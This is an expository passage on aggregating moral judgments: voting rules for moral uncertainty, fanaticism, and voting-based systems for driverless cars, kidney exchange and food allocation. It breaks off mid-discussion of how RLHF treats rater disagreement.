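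Adler also says that we do not think of moral goodness as coming in degrees, which seems too strong. People readily say that murder is much worse than lying. It is harder to compare the strength of different advisors' moral preferences. Without a common unit, the numbers that represent one advisor's preferences would describe them just as well if they were all multiplied by 100, but that change could let her decide every question.

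### Opinions about other people's well-being

Adler's article has drawn little response, and its publisher's page lists only four works that cite it. Economists had already studied a related problem, which they call extensive social choice. Suppose the members of the drug committee agree that only the patients' well-being matters, but disagree about how well off each patient would be under each scheme. The problem is to combine these opinions into one ranking of the schemes. Adler's framework is more general, because his advisors may also care about other things, such as liberty.

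Kamaga (2007), in *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice: a further observation*, traces extensive social choice to work by Patrick Suppes in 1966. In Kamaga's version, each person ranks positions such as "being the first patient under *a*" and "being the second patient under *b*". This gives the rule that combines the rankings much more information than Arrow allowed. Yet Kevin Roberts proved in 1980 that the extra information does not prevent dictatorship if the rule must handle every combination of opinions, give a complete and transitive ranking, and meet suitable versions of weak Pareto and independence. One person then gets her way whenever she thinks she herself would be better off in one outcome than in another.

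*Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values* (1992) gives the related result that a society can weigh one person's gains against another's losses, but must rely on a single person's opinion of how large those gains and losses are.

The ways around these results resemble Adler's. In *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice*, Ooghe and Lauwers (2005) found that rules without a dictator are possible if the social ranking can be incomplete, if well-being can be measured precisely enough, or if different judges' scales are comparable. According to Kamaga, Wulf Gaertner avoided dictatorship in 1992 by dropping the independence condition.

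Kamaga keeps the ranking complete but weakens transitivity, so that it applies to "better than" and not to "equally good". The main rule this allows, which Sen had already studied, treats options as equally good when people disagree about them. For the original drug committee, all three schemes would be equally good. If the two supporters of the lottery switched to the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, then *a* would be exactly as good as both *b* and *c*, although *b* would be better than *c*.

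## Can moral theories vote when one person is unsure between them?

The drug committee's members disagreed with one another, but a single member may also be torn between moral theories. Her credence in a theory is how probable she thinks it is that the theory is true. Suppose it is divided like this:

| Credence | What the theory cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Total benefit | *a* | *b* | *c* |
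| 35% | The worst off | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 25% | Equal chances | *c* | *b* | *a* |

If she follows the most likely theory, she chooses *a*, even though she is 60% confident that it is the worst of the three options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that she treat the theories as voters, weight each by her credence in it, and use the Borda count. Option *b* then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 for *c* and 0.80 for *a*. It also wins each pairwise vote, by 60% to 40% against *a* and 75% to 25% against *c*.

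*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates another defect of following the most likely theory. Someone is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true but divides that credence equally among ten versions, so each gets 9%. Her other 10% goes to egoism, so egoism is her most likely theory and she has to follow it.

### Why not calculate expected moral value?

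If every theory measured moral value on the same scale, she could multiply each theory's value for an option by her credence in the theory and add up the results:

Expected value of *x* = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (value of *x* on theory *i*)

People are usually advised to handle uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for moral uncertainty too, under the name of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They imagine someone who isn't sure whether chickens count as persons, and so whether she may eat one. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

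But some theories only rank options. As MacAskill and colleagues read Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Other theories give the gaps sizes, but on scales that may not be comparable. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years, and a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, values it by the square root of its length. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. For a 64-year-old, they are still worth 9 on the utilitarian scale but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the prioritarian one. So one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units if we match the scales on the younger person, and about 17 if we match them on the older one.

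A vote avoids the problem because it needs only rankings. But the reason for voting here differs from the reasons that applied to the committee. The theories' votes are not evidence about the truth, since her credences already reflect whatever evidence she has for each theory. Fairness doesn't obviously apply either. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected to an earlier voting proposal that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if no fact settles how two scales compare, any choice of units favors one theory, and giving theories an equal say, weighted by her credence in each, is a way to avoid taking sides.

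### The case for Borda

MacAskill and colleagues reject voting rules that always elect an option if it beats every other in pairwise votes, because these rules can respond perversely to new arguments. In one of their cases, a military commander has four options, here labeled *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and some credence in each of five moral theories.

| Share of credence before | Share after | Ranking |
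|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 5/20 | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | *z*, *w*, *y*, *x* |
| 4/16 | 4/20 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| 1/16 | 5/20 | *y*, *z*, *x*, *w* |

The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is the mildest, first chooses *z*. The commander then hears a good argument for the last theory, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. Maximin now chooses *x*, even though that theory ranks *x* below *z*. The Borda count, by contrast, switches from *w*, which that theory ranks last, to *z*, which it ranks second.

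Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule of the rejected kind has this flaw. Of the commonly discussed rules, only points systems avoid it. MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda among these by also requiring that all options tie if, for every pair, each order is equally likely to be right. Someone with 50% credence in the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* and 50% in *c*, *b*, *a* must then be indifferent among the three. But she might prefer *b* because it can't be the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if we should be neutral about risk when we can calculate expected value, we should be neutral here too. But a risk-neutral person would be indifferent only if *b* lay halfway between the others in value, and a theory that merely ranks options doesn't place it there. Borda does so by spacing the ranks equally, which gives such theories a measure of distance they were supposed to lack.

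The best-known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can manipulate it by misreporting their rankings. This matters less when one person is weighing moral theories, because she would only be deceiving herself if she misreported what a theory implies.

### What counts as one option?

In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, a runaway train is heading for five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first and doing nothing last, and 60% in two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. The Borda count favors flicking the switch. But if Sophie can flick the switch left or right, with the same result, and counts these as two options, the Borda count favors doing nothing.

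MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size. If the switch has size 1/3, its two versions get 1/6 each, so splitting it changes nothing. This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to decide each option's original size, which the moral theories don't settle. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also finds the Borda count implausibly sensitive to near-duplicates and to clearly inferior options, and proposes a version that weights the comparisons differently depending on the profile.

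Withdrawing an option can change the winner too, as it did when the hospital could no longer choose the lottery. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this, partly because nobody could carry out a Borda count over every conceivable option. The committee member in the opening case needn't worry, because *b* beats both alternatives and still wins whatever sizes she gives them and whichever of the two is withdrawn.

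### Adding back the strength of a preference

Her choice does depend on ignoring how strongly each theory favors its first choice. Suppose the total-benefit theory values *a*, *b* and *c* at 100, 1 and 0, and the equal-chances theory values *c*, *b* and *a* at 100, 1 and 0. The theory about the worst off spaces its options evenly. For theories like these, which measure gaps on incomparable scales, MacAskill and colleagues replace Borda with variance voting. It rescales each theory's values so that they have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are:

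Rescaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.07 for *c*, −0.02 for *b* and −0.04 for *a*. The rankings haven't changed, but *c* now wins.

A person will often have credence in both kinds of theory. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively combine all the theories in one calculation, giving Borda scores the same variance as the other theories' values. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney argues that the difficulty goes well beyond these two kinds. A theory might allow infinite values, measure value along several dimensions, or only divide options into permissible and impermissible. He tentatively considers it least bad to combine similar theories first and then combine the results.

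Combining in stages can produce the perverse response to new arguments that Borda was meant to avoid. Suppose someone has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, with *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. Two other theories share a scale. One, with credence 2/9, values *a*, *b* and *c* at 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with credence 3/9, values them at 0, 10 and 20. Combining these two gives a weak preference for *c*, which then counts with their full weight of 5/9, so *c* wins. If she rules out the theory with credence 2/9, the first theory has 4/7 of her credence and *a* wins, even though the theory she ruled out favored *a*.

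Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues that their own method has the same problem when the facts are uncertain, since one theory may favor *a* if the facts are one way and *c* if they are another. They reply that the person should average over facts and theories together. They accept the drawback that this overrides any theory with its own view of how to treat risk, such as one that requires people to avoid the worst possible outcome.

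A further objection, from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that following the likeliest theory can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices, and that the problem extends to Borda and variance voting. Voting can do this when, for example, a person finds three theories equally likely and faces three yes-or-no choices. Suppose each "yes" gains 1 on two of the theories and loses 3 on the third, and the theory that loses is different each time. "Yes" wins every vote by two to one, yet the total is −1 on all three theories.

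### Fanaticism

The case for ignoring stakes is strongest when one theory treats them as enormous. That theory can then determine what someone should do even if she has very little credence in it, a problem known as fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. Someone has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that the left-hand room's four residents are still inside. The robot's designers give it 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory of strict duties to people in visible danger.

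| Room | Utilitarian value (99%) | Duty-based value (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory to which it gives 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected value is as fanatical as a rule can be on their definition. They suggest replacing the weighted average with the weighted median, which is not fanatical at all. In this example, the weighted median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left.

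Infinite values cause an even worse problem. If lying is infinitely wrong on one theory, any credence in that theory forbids every lie. But a person should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save a life is infinitely wrong. When lying would save a life, both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues note that infinite values cause the same trouble under ordinary uncertainty, for instance about heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. They add that theories with absolute prohibitions may be best understood as ranking options without assigning them numbers. The Borda count can then handle these theories, and one with 1% credence gets 1% of the vote.

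This protection is a drawback when much more is at stake on the less likely theory. For example, a person may be considering an act that would seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. They have 51% credence in a theory on which the act is slightly better than doing nothing and 49% in one on which it is gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues call it reckless to go ahead, and they would compare expected values if the theories' scales are comparable. But a Borda count with two options is a majority vote, so it favors the act.

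Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, seeks a compromise in which each theory gets the same number of points, divided among the options in proportion to their value under that theory. The points are spread almost evenly when the values differ little. But this method needs a scale of value with a meaningful zero. Options worth 100 and 90 would get 53% and 47% of the points, while options worth 10 and 0 would get 100% and 0%, although the gap is the same.

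### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, since every vote for an option it dreads gives that option a chance. The person actually takes the option with the most votes, to avoid adopting one with almost no support. Because the delegates are imaginary, she can stipulate that they continue to believe in the lottery.

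For the drug schemes, the parliament might have 40 delegates for total benefit, 35 for the worst off and 25 for equal chances. If they all vote for their first choices, they expect a lottery with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. Suppose each delegate rates her best option 1 and her worst 0. The total-benefit delegates prefer getting *b* for certain to this lottery if they rate *b* above about 0.62, and the equal-chances delegates do if they rate it above about 0.38. If both groups prefer *b* to the lottery, they can agree on it. Without a deal, *a* wins with 40 votes. The parliament's result, unlike the Borda count's, can therefore depend on how good the compromise is, and this requires no common scale. A theory also can't gain delegates by attaching huge values to everything.

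The results of Newberry and Ord's parliamentary approach depend on how many choices the delegates decide at once. If they bargained over the three yes-or-no choices together, they could agree to reject them all, but if they take the choices one at a time, they can make the same mistake as a simple vote. Newberry and Ord admit that a single negotiation over all of life's decisions would avoid this but would be impossible to carry out. They also leave the bargaining rules open, so their approach is closer to a family of methods than to one rule.

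### Learning agents whose theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021, first released in 2020), Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting methods on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. The agents faced trolley problems on a small grid, with their credence split between a utilitarian theory and one that counts only the harm an agent causes.

In the first method, Nash voting, each theory had its own learning program, which spent a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. Both programs learned to spend all their votes at once, so the theory with more credence won, regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems on one budget, the programs saved some votes for the second if little was at stake in the first. Nash voting also almost never chose a compromise. For example, when one theory favored pushing a man onto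 the track and the other favored doing nothing, a compromise would be to divert the trolley toward two people.

Variance voting responded to the number of people at risk and did choose the compromise. But Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people and that neither theory ever favored. In many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action increased the spread of the utilitarian values more than the spread of the other theory's values, so rescaling shrank the rest of the utilitarian vote. Nash voting was immune to this effect.

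The 2025 paper *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes another way to combine moral theories, in which a planner can give some theories strict priority over others. In the paper's example, the utilitarian plan is to steal insulin and the plan that follows an absolute rule is to wait, so the planner chooses the plan of whichever theory has priority. The planner compares plans through arguments about their possible outcomes only when theories have equal rank.

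*Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences vary with the situation, as in its example of a personal assistant that plans holidays. Maximizing expected value can then lead to an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative, which cannot happen with fixed credences. Suppose one theory assigns two trips values of 10 and 9, and another assigns them 2 and 1. If the assistant gives the first theory 20% of the weight when it assesses the first trip but 80% when it assesses the second, the trips score 3.6 and 7.4, and it books the second trip even though both theories rank the first higher.

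## How have people's moral judgments been turned into automatic decisions?

People can't vote on every decision when software makes thousands a day or has to make one in a fraction of a second. Some researchers have therefore asked people about a sample of cases, used the answers to predict how each person would vote on any other case, and combined the predicted votes to decide that case.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made the fullest early attempt to automate moral judgments in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They asked whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two possible outcomes of such a crash. In one case, the car can kill either a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or a group of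 passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. The data cover 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a programmer has no agreed statement of ethical principles to put into the car, and that a society's opinions can stand in for one. They do not assume that the majority knows the moral truth. The car uses the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

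### From 14 answers to a vote

The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes from each voter.
2. Use them to fit a model of that voter's preferences, which covers outcomes she has never seen.
3. Combine all the voters' models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to choose an outcome.

The computer describes each outcome by 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as man, pregnant woman, male athlete and dog), and how many there are in total. Each voter's model is a list of 23 weights, one for each number. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

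The model is Thurstone's, so random error sometimes leads the voter to choose the outcome with the lower score. If β is her list of weights, then:

P(she prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

The term in brackets is the difference between the two outcomes' features, and multiplying it by the weights gives the difference between their scores. If the scores differ by 1, she prefers the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 98% of the time. The fitted weights are the maximum likelihood estimate from her answers.

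Fourteen answers are too few to determine a voter's 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues ran simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five options to choose from. Votes based on the fitted models produced the same winner as votes based on the true weights 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% with 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 75% and 88%. The researchers accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, and point to later work that predicts people's answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Millions of answers can then help to fit each model, but a voter's model becomes partly a guess based on other people's answers.

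### Why the voting rule stops mattering

A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the third step replaces them with a single model whose weights are the average of all the voters' weights. The fourth step applies a voting rule. The choice of rule decided the winner on the drug committee's ballots, but it makes almost no difference here because of a relation between options that Noothigattu and colleagues call swap-dominance.

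Option *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* is at least as common among the ballots as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. The following profile of 100 voters, adapted from one of the paper's examples, meets this condition.

| Voters | Ranking | Voters with the twin ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 35 |
| 10 | *a*, *c*, *b* | 10 |
| 10 | *c*, *a*, *b* | 0 |

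Under the Borda count, *a* wins with 135 points to 125 for *b*. Pairwise majority voting also elects *a*, which beats *b* by 55 to 45. Under plurality, *a* and *b* tie with 45 first places each.

*b* cannot win without *a* under any rule that treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for moving up a ballot. Suppose such a rule elected *b* but not *a*. Swapping *a* and *b* on the surplus ballots, here the ten that rank *c* first and have no twins, moves *b* up and *a* down, so *b* must still win and *a* must still lose. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names *a* and *b* swapped, so a rule that treats options alike must now elect *a* and not *b*, which is a contradiction.

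In Thurstone's model, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score, because the errors are equally large for both. The highest-scoring option is therefore a winner under plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Bucklin, and the car only has to compare scores. Withdrawing a losing option can otherwise change the winner under the Borda count, as it did when the hospital could no longer run its lottery, but it never does in this model.

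Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to relations weaker than swap-dominance, such as being preferred by a majority. They find that many well-known rules still pick the same option, as long as the model of the population puts all the options in one consistent order. They suggest that a designer could justify the system's decisions by citing the good properties of all these rules.

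That seems too generous, because the rules agree only after averaging has removed the disagreement they are meant to settle. On the drug committee's ballots, no option swap-dominates another. For instance, six members rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and none has the twin ranking, but five rank them *b*, *c*, *a* and none has the twin of that. A single list of weights can't produce such a profile. It represents the whole population as one person who sometimes makes random mistakes, and the majorities it produces never form a cycle, however divided the real voters are.

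### What the average leaves out

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the choice based on the average weights with the Borda winner in a sample of votes from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

These figures measure how well the average reproduces a vote among the fitted models. They don't show that the models match the people who visited the website, since nobody knows how all 1.3 million would vote on a new dilemma. They also don't measure how often the choice is morally right, because there is no list of correct answers to check it against. The overall figure of 98.2% doesn't show whether the remaining 1.8% are the cases that divide people most.

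Averaging is most likely to go wrong in those cases. Suppose two outcomes differ only in one contested feature, to which 60% of voters give a weight of +1 and the other 40% a weight of −2. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the car chooses the outcome without the feature. But by the formula above, voters in the larger group choose the outcome with the feature 84% of the time, and those in the smaller group 2% of the time. That outcome would therefore win a vote among the models by about 51% to 49%. If nobody made random errors, it would win by 60% to 40%.

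The smaller group wins because its weights are larger. But in this model, a large weight only means that someone's answers are very consistent. That consistency may come from deep conviction or from applying a crude rule without much thought. On the epistemic view of voting, consistency might justify extra influence if consistent voters were also right more often, but a prejudiced voter can be consistent too. A proceduralist who wants every person to count equally has no reason to accept the unequal influence.

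### What happens to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, removed this source of inequality by giving every voter's list of weights the same overall size. They then asked how a minority fares when the population consists of two groups and everyone within each group agrees.

A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between two groups' arrows measures how much they disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree about half of all pairs of options, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The average of the arrows lies somewhere between the two. Of the pairs on which the groups disagree, the share that the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

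| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the two groups disagree most. The decision depends only on the direction of the average arrow. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the average and hardly changes its direction.

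Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison. If each case were decided by a separate majority vote, the same 70% would win every time and the minority would get nothing, so averaging looks generous by comparison. Feffer and colleagues instead compare averaging with a proportional share, which is a reasonable standard for a system that will settle many disputes between the same groups.

The small concession disappears if people answer strategically. A minority of 30% can exaggerate to turn the average up to 25 degrees from whatever the majority reports. But the majority can always cancel this by exaggerating in the other direction, so that the average points exactly where the majority wants. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. Sometimes no such equilibrium exists, because at least one group always has a reason to change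 its report. With a minority of 30%, this happens when the groups are at least about 155 degrees apart. With a minority of 45%, it happens from about 125 degrees.

Visitors to the Moral Machine probably didn't reason like this. They compared outcomes and never reported weights directly, and the site was originally built to study how people judge such cases. The incentive would be much stronger if a government announced that the answers would control every car on the road.

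Feffer and colleagues discuss using medians, since a few extreme reports can't move a median far. If the system takes the median of each weight separately, no single voter in their setting gains by lying. But the larger group then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest, because the median voter on each weight always belongs to that group.

Another option is to pick one voter at random and use her weights. This gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's answers matter only if she is picked. But one eccentric person could end up deciding for everyone. Drawing a new voter for each crash would limit any one person's influence, but then two identical cars in identical situations might act differently. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula is enough where values really conflict, and also recommend giving people ways to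 debate and reconcile those values.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Weights do less harm if they can only break ties. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used them this way in simulated kidney exchanges, which are for patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. If each donor's kidney suits the other's patient, the two pairs can trade, and longer loops are possible too. A computer looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney, and often finds several sets that tie.

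Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty said it ought to consider age, although the instructions had used age as an example. Health problems that people see as controllable had 53 mentions, other health problems had 44, and whether a patient has dependents was fourth with 18. The researchers gave each of the top three attributes two possible values, which makes eight types of patient. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of types and said who should get the kidney.

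| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often chosen | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
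| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which in this case also gives the same order as a Borda count. Unlike the driverless car system, the model pools all 8,092 answers instead of modeling each voter separately, so the scores can't show whether the participants nearly agreed or split into camps.

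The scores estimate how people choose, not the value of saving each patient. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that even if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's life isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. The choice of scale could matter even for breaking ties. Suppose one plan saves the top and bottom types in the table, and another saves two patients of the second type. With the fitted scores, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.472. If the scores instead fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the second plan would win by 1.998 to 1.993.

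Freedman and colleagues also tried those nearly equal scores, and the choice of set made very little difference in their simulations. The results depended on the order of the types. With either set, the algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to choose among the plans that achieved it.

The scores still had a large effect. Over five simulated years, both the standard algorithm and the one with scores found a match for about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm matched all eight patient types at about the same rate, but with scores, the highest-scoring type was matched almost twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Too few kidneys suit these patients, so a tie-break often decides who gets one. Freedman and colleagues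 advise against using their scores in a real exchange, because their participants may not represent the public and had no expert advice, for instance about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Letting predicted voters share out food

The food charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh collects surplus food from shops, and volunteers deliver it to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organizations were receiving 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity for a year to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The main question was how to weigh need against distance, since poorer neighborhoods are often a longer drive from the donors.

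The voters were 23 people involved in the service: staff, volunteers, donors and representatives of the recipient organizations. The people who eat the food did not vote, and the organizations spoke for them. Each voter compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty rate, date of last donation and a few other factors. For each new donation, every voter's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

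Almost all participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, and Lee and colleagues used these shares to weight the Borda count. The participants' reasons were partly epistemic. They thought the staff knew most about the whole operation and the volunteers had useful experience of both ends of a delivery, whereas donors are no longer involved once the food leaves the building.

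With so few voters and no need for a split-second decision, the system can skip the averaging step, so the choice of voting rule matters again. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy and study which rules are robust to errors in the voter models. They use Mallows's noise model, but assume that each voter has her own true ranking and treat the software's prediction as a noisy version of it.

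This gives Condorcet's approach a correct answer to estimate, whether or not there is a moral truth. That answer is the result the real voters would produce, and a researcher can measure the software's error rate by asking those voters more questions. The models predicted about 90% of the food charity voters' comparisons correctly.

Kahng and colleagues prove that if one option has a clear lead over another in the true Borda count, a Borda count of the predicted ballots is very unlikely to reverse their order, and the risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. This guarantee does not hold for any rule that follows the pairwise majorities when they contain no cycle, such as Kemeny, Copeland or ranked pairs.

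Errors in predicting voters' rankings can reverse a majority decision. Suppose 55% of voters rank three food pantries *x*, *y*, *z* and 45% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, so the majority prefers *x* to *y*. Suppose also that the software orders two pantries correctly 80% of the time if they are next to each other in a voter's ranking and so, under Mallows's model, 91% of the time if they are two places apart. It will then get *x* and *y* wrong 20% of the time for the larger group, who rank them next to each other, but only 9% of the time for the smaller group. The predicted vote for *x* over *y* is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.09, or about 48%, so *y* wins, and adding voters makes this mistake more certain.

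The Borda count elects *y* on both the true and the predicted ballots, so by this test it makes no mistake. But that will not reassure someone who thinks *x* should win because most people prefer it to each of the others. Kahng and colleagues' result is a reason to use Borda only if the Borda winner is an acceptable outcome. They also chose Borda because it is easy to explain. The software can show how highly each group of voters ranked a recommended pantry and how the pantry stands out.

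The food system came closest to everyday use. Lee and colleagues built it into the charity's existing contact-management software, where it shows a staff member the 12 highest-ranked organizations and she makes the decision. Participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. In a test on records of past donations rather than live deliveries, it spread food more equitably than the staff had without increasing travel distances. The kidney scores were used only in a simulator, and Noothigattu and colleagues describe their driverless car system as a proof of concept.

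### Do the models think like the voters?

A model can predict people's answers without weighing the features as they do. To examine this, Lee and colleagues also asked participants to write their own rules, assigning points to each feature. Fifteen participants then compared the model fitted to their choices with the one based on their own rule, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule.

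Some of the models fitted to volunteers' answers included patterns that the volunteers rejected, such as a steady preference for larger organizations. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided when writing her own rule that size should not matter. For another volunteer, the fitted model predicted 56% of her answers to new questions, while her own rule predicted 80%.

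The manager of a shelter and food pantry had the opposite result. His fitted model predicted 90% of his answers and his rule only 76%, but he chose the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right, a more accurate model would only have reproduced more of his mistakes. So even for one person, researchers have to decide whether to model her answers or the principles she accepts after reflection.

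Vijay Keswani and colleagues found similar complications in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), for which they interviewed 20 people about how they would choose between kidney patients. The participants used different shortcuts to simplify the decision, sometimes changed their minds, and were not always confident in their answers.

Even a sensible rule for choosing between patients can be impossible to express by giving each patient a score. Suppose someone gives a kidney to the younger patient if the age gap is more than ten years, and otherwise to the one who drank less. The patients are a heavy drinker of 30, a moderate drinker of 38 and a nondrinker of 46. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the ages are close and each drank less, but she prefers the first to the third, who is 16 years older. Her preferences form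 a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

People also sometimes change their own answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and others asked more than 400 people about pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time. The weights fitted to some people's answers also shifted between sessions, and the models' predictions became less accurate over time.

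People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If a person's answers vary at random around a settled view, and she answers a repeated question differently 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that view will match only 89% of her answers. But she may have changed some answers because she thought about the question and improved her view. A system should ignore a lapse of attention and update after a change of mind, but the two can look the same in the data. The food charity's voters could correct their models, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions after writing down their rules. The Moral Machine data contain only about 14 answers from each visitor, so they offer little opportunity for such corrections.

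## What happens when moral disagreement is treated as noise?

Chatbot makers also fit models to people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show a person, known as a rater, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, which gives each answer a single score, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The scoring model has no information about who made each choice, so it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one underlying quality (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). This is reasonable when raters check arithmetic, but they also judge answers to moral questions.

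Suppose 55% of raters choose answer *x* over answer *y*. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent and picks *x* 55% of the time, or 55% of raters would always pick *x* and the other 45% would always pick *y*. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask each rater to make the comparison again. Nearly indifferent raters would repeat their choice only about half the time, while raters with firm views would always repeat it.

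The difference matters because training can magnify a small gap. In an idealized version of the method:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*k* × score)

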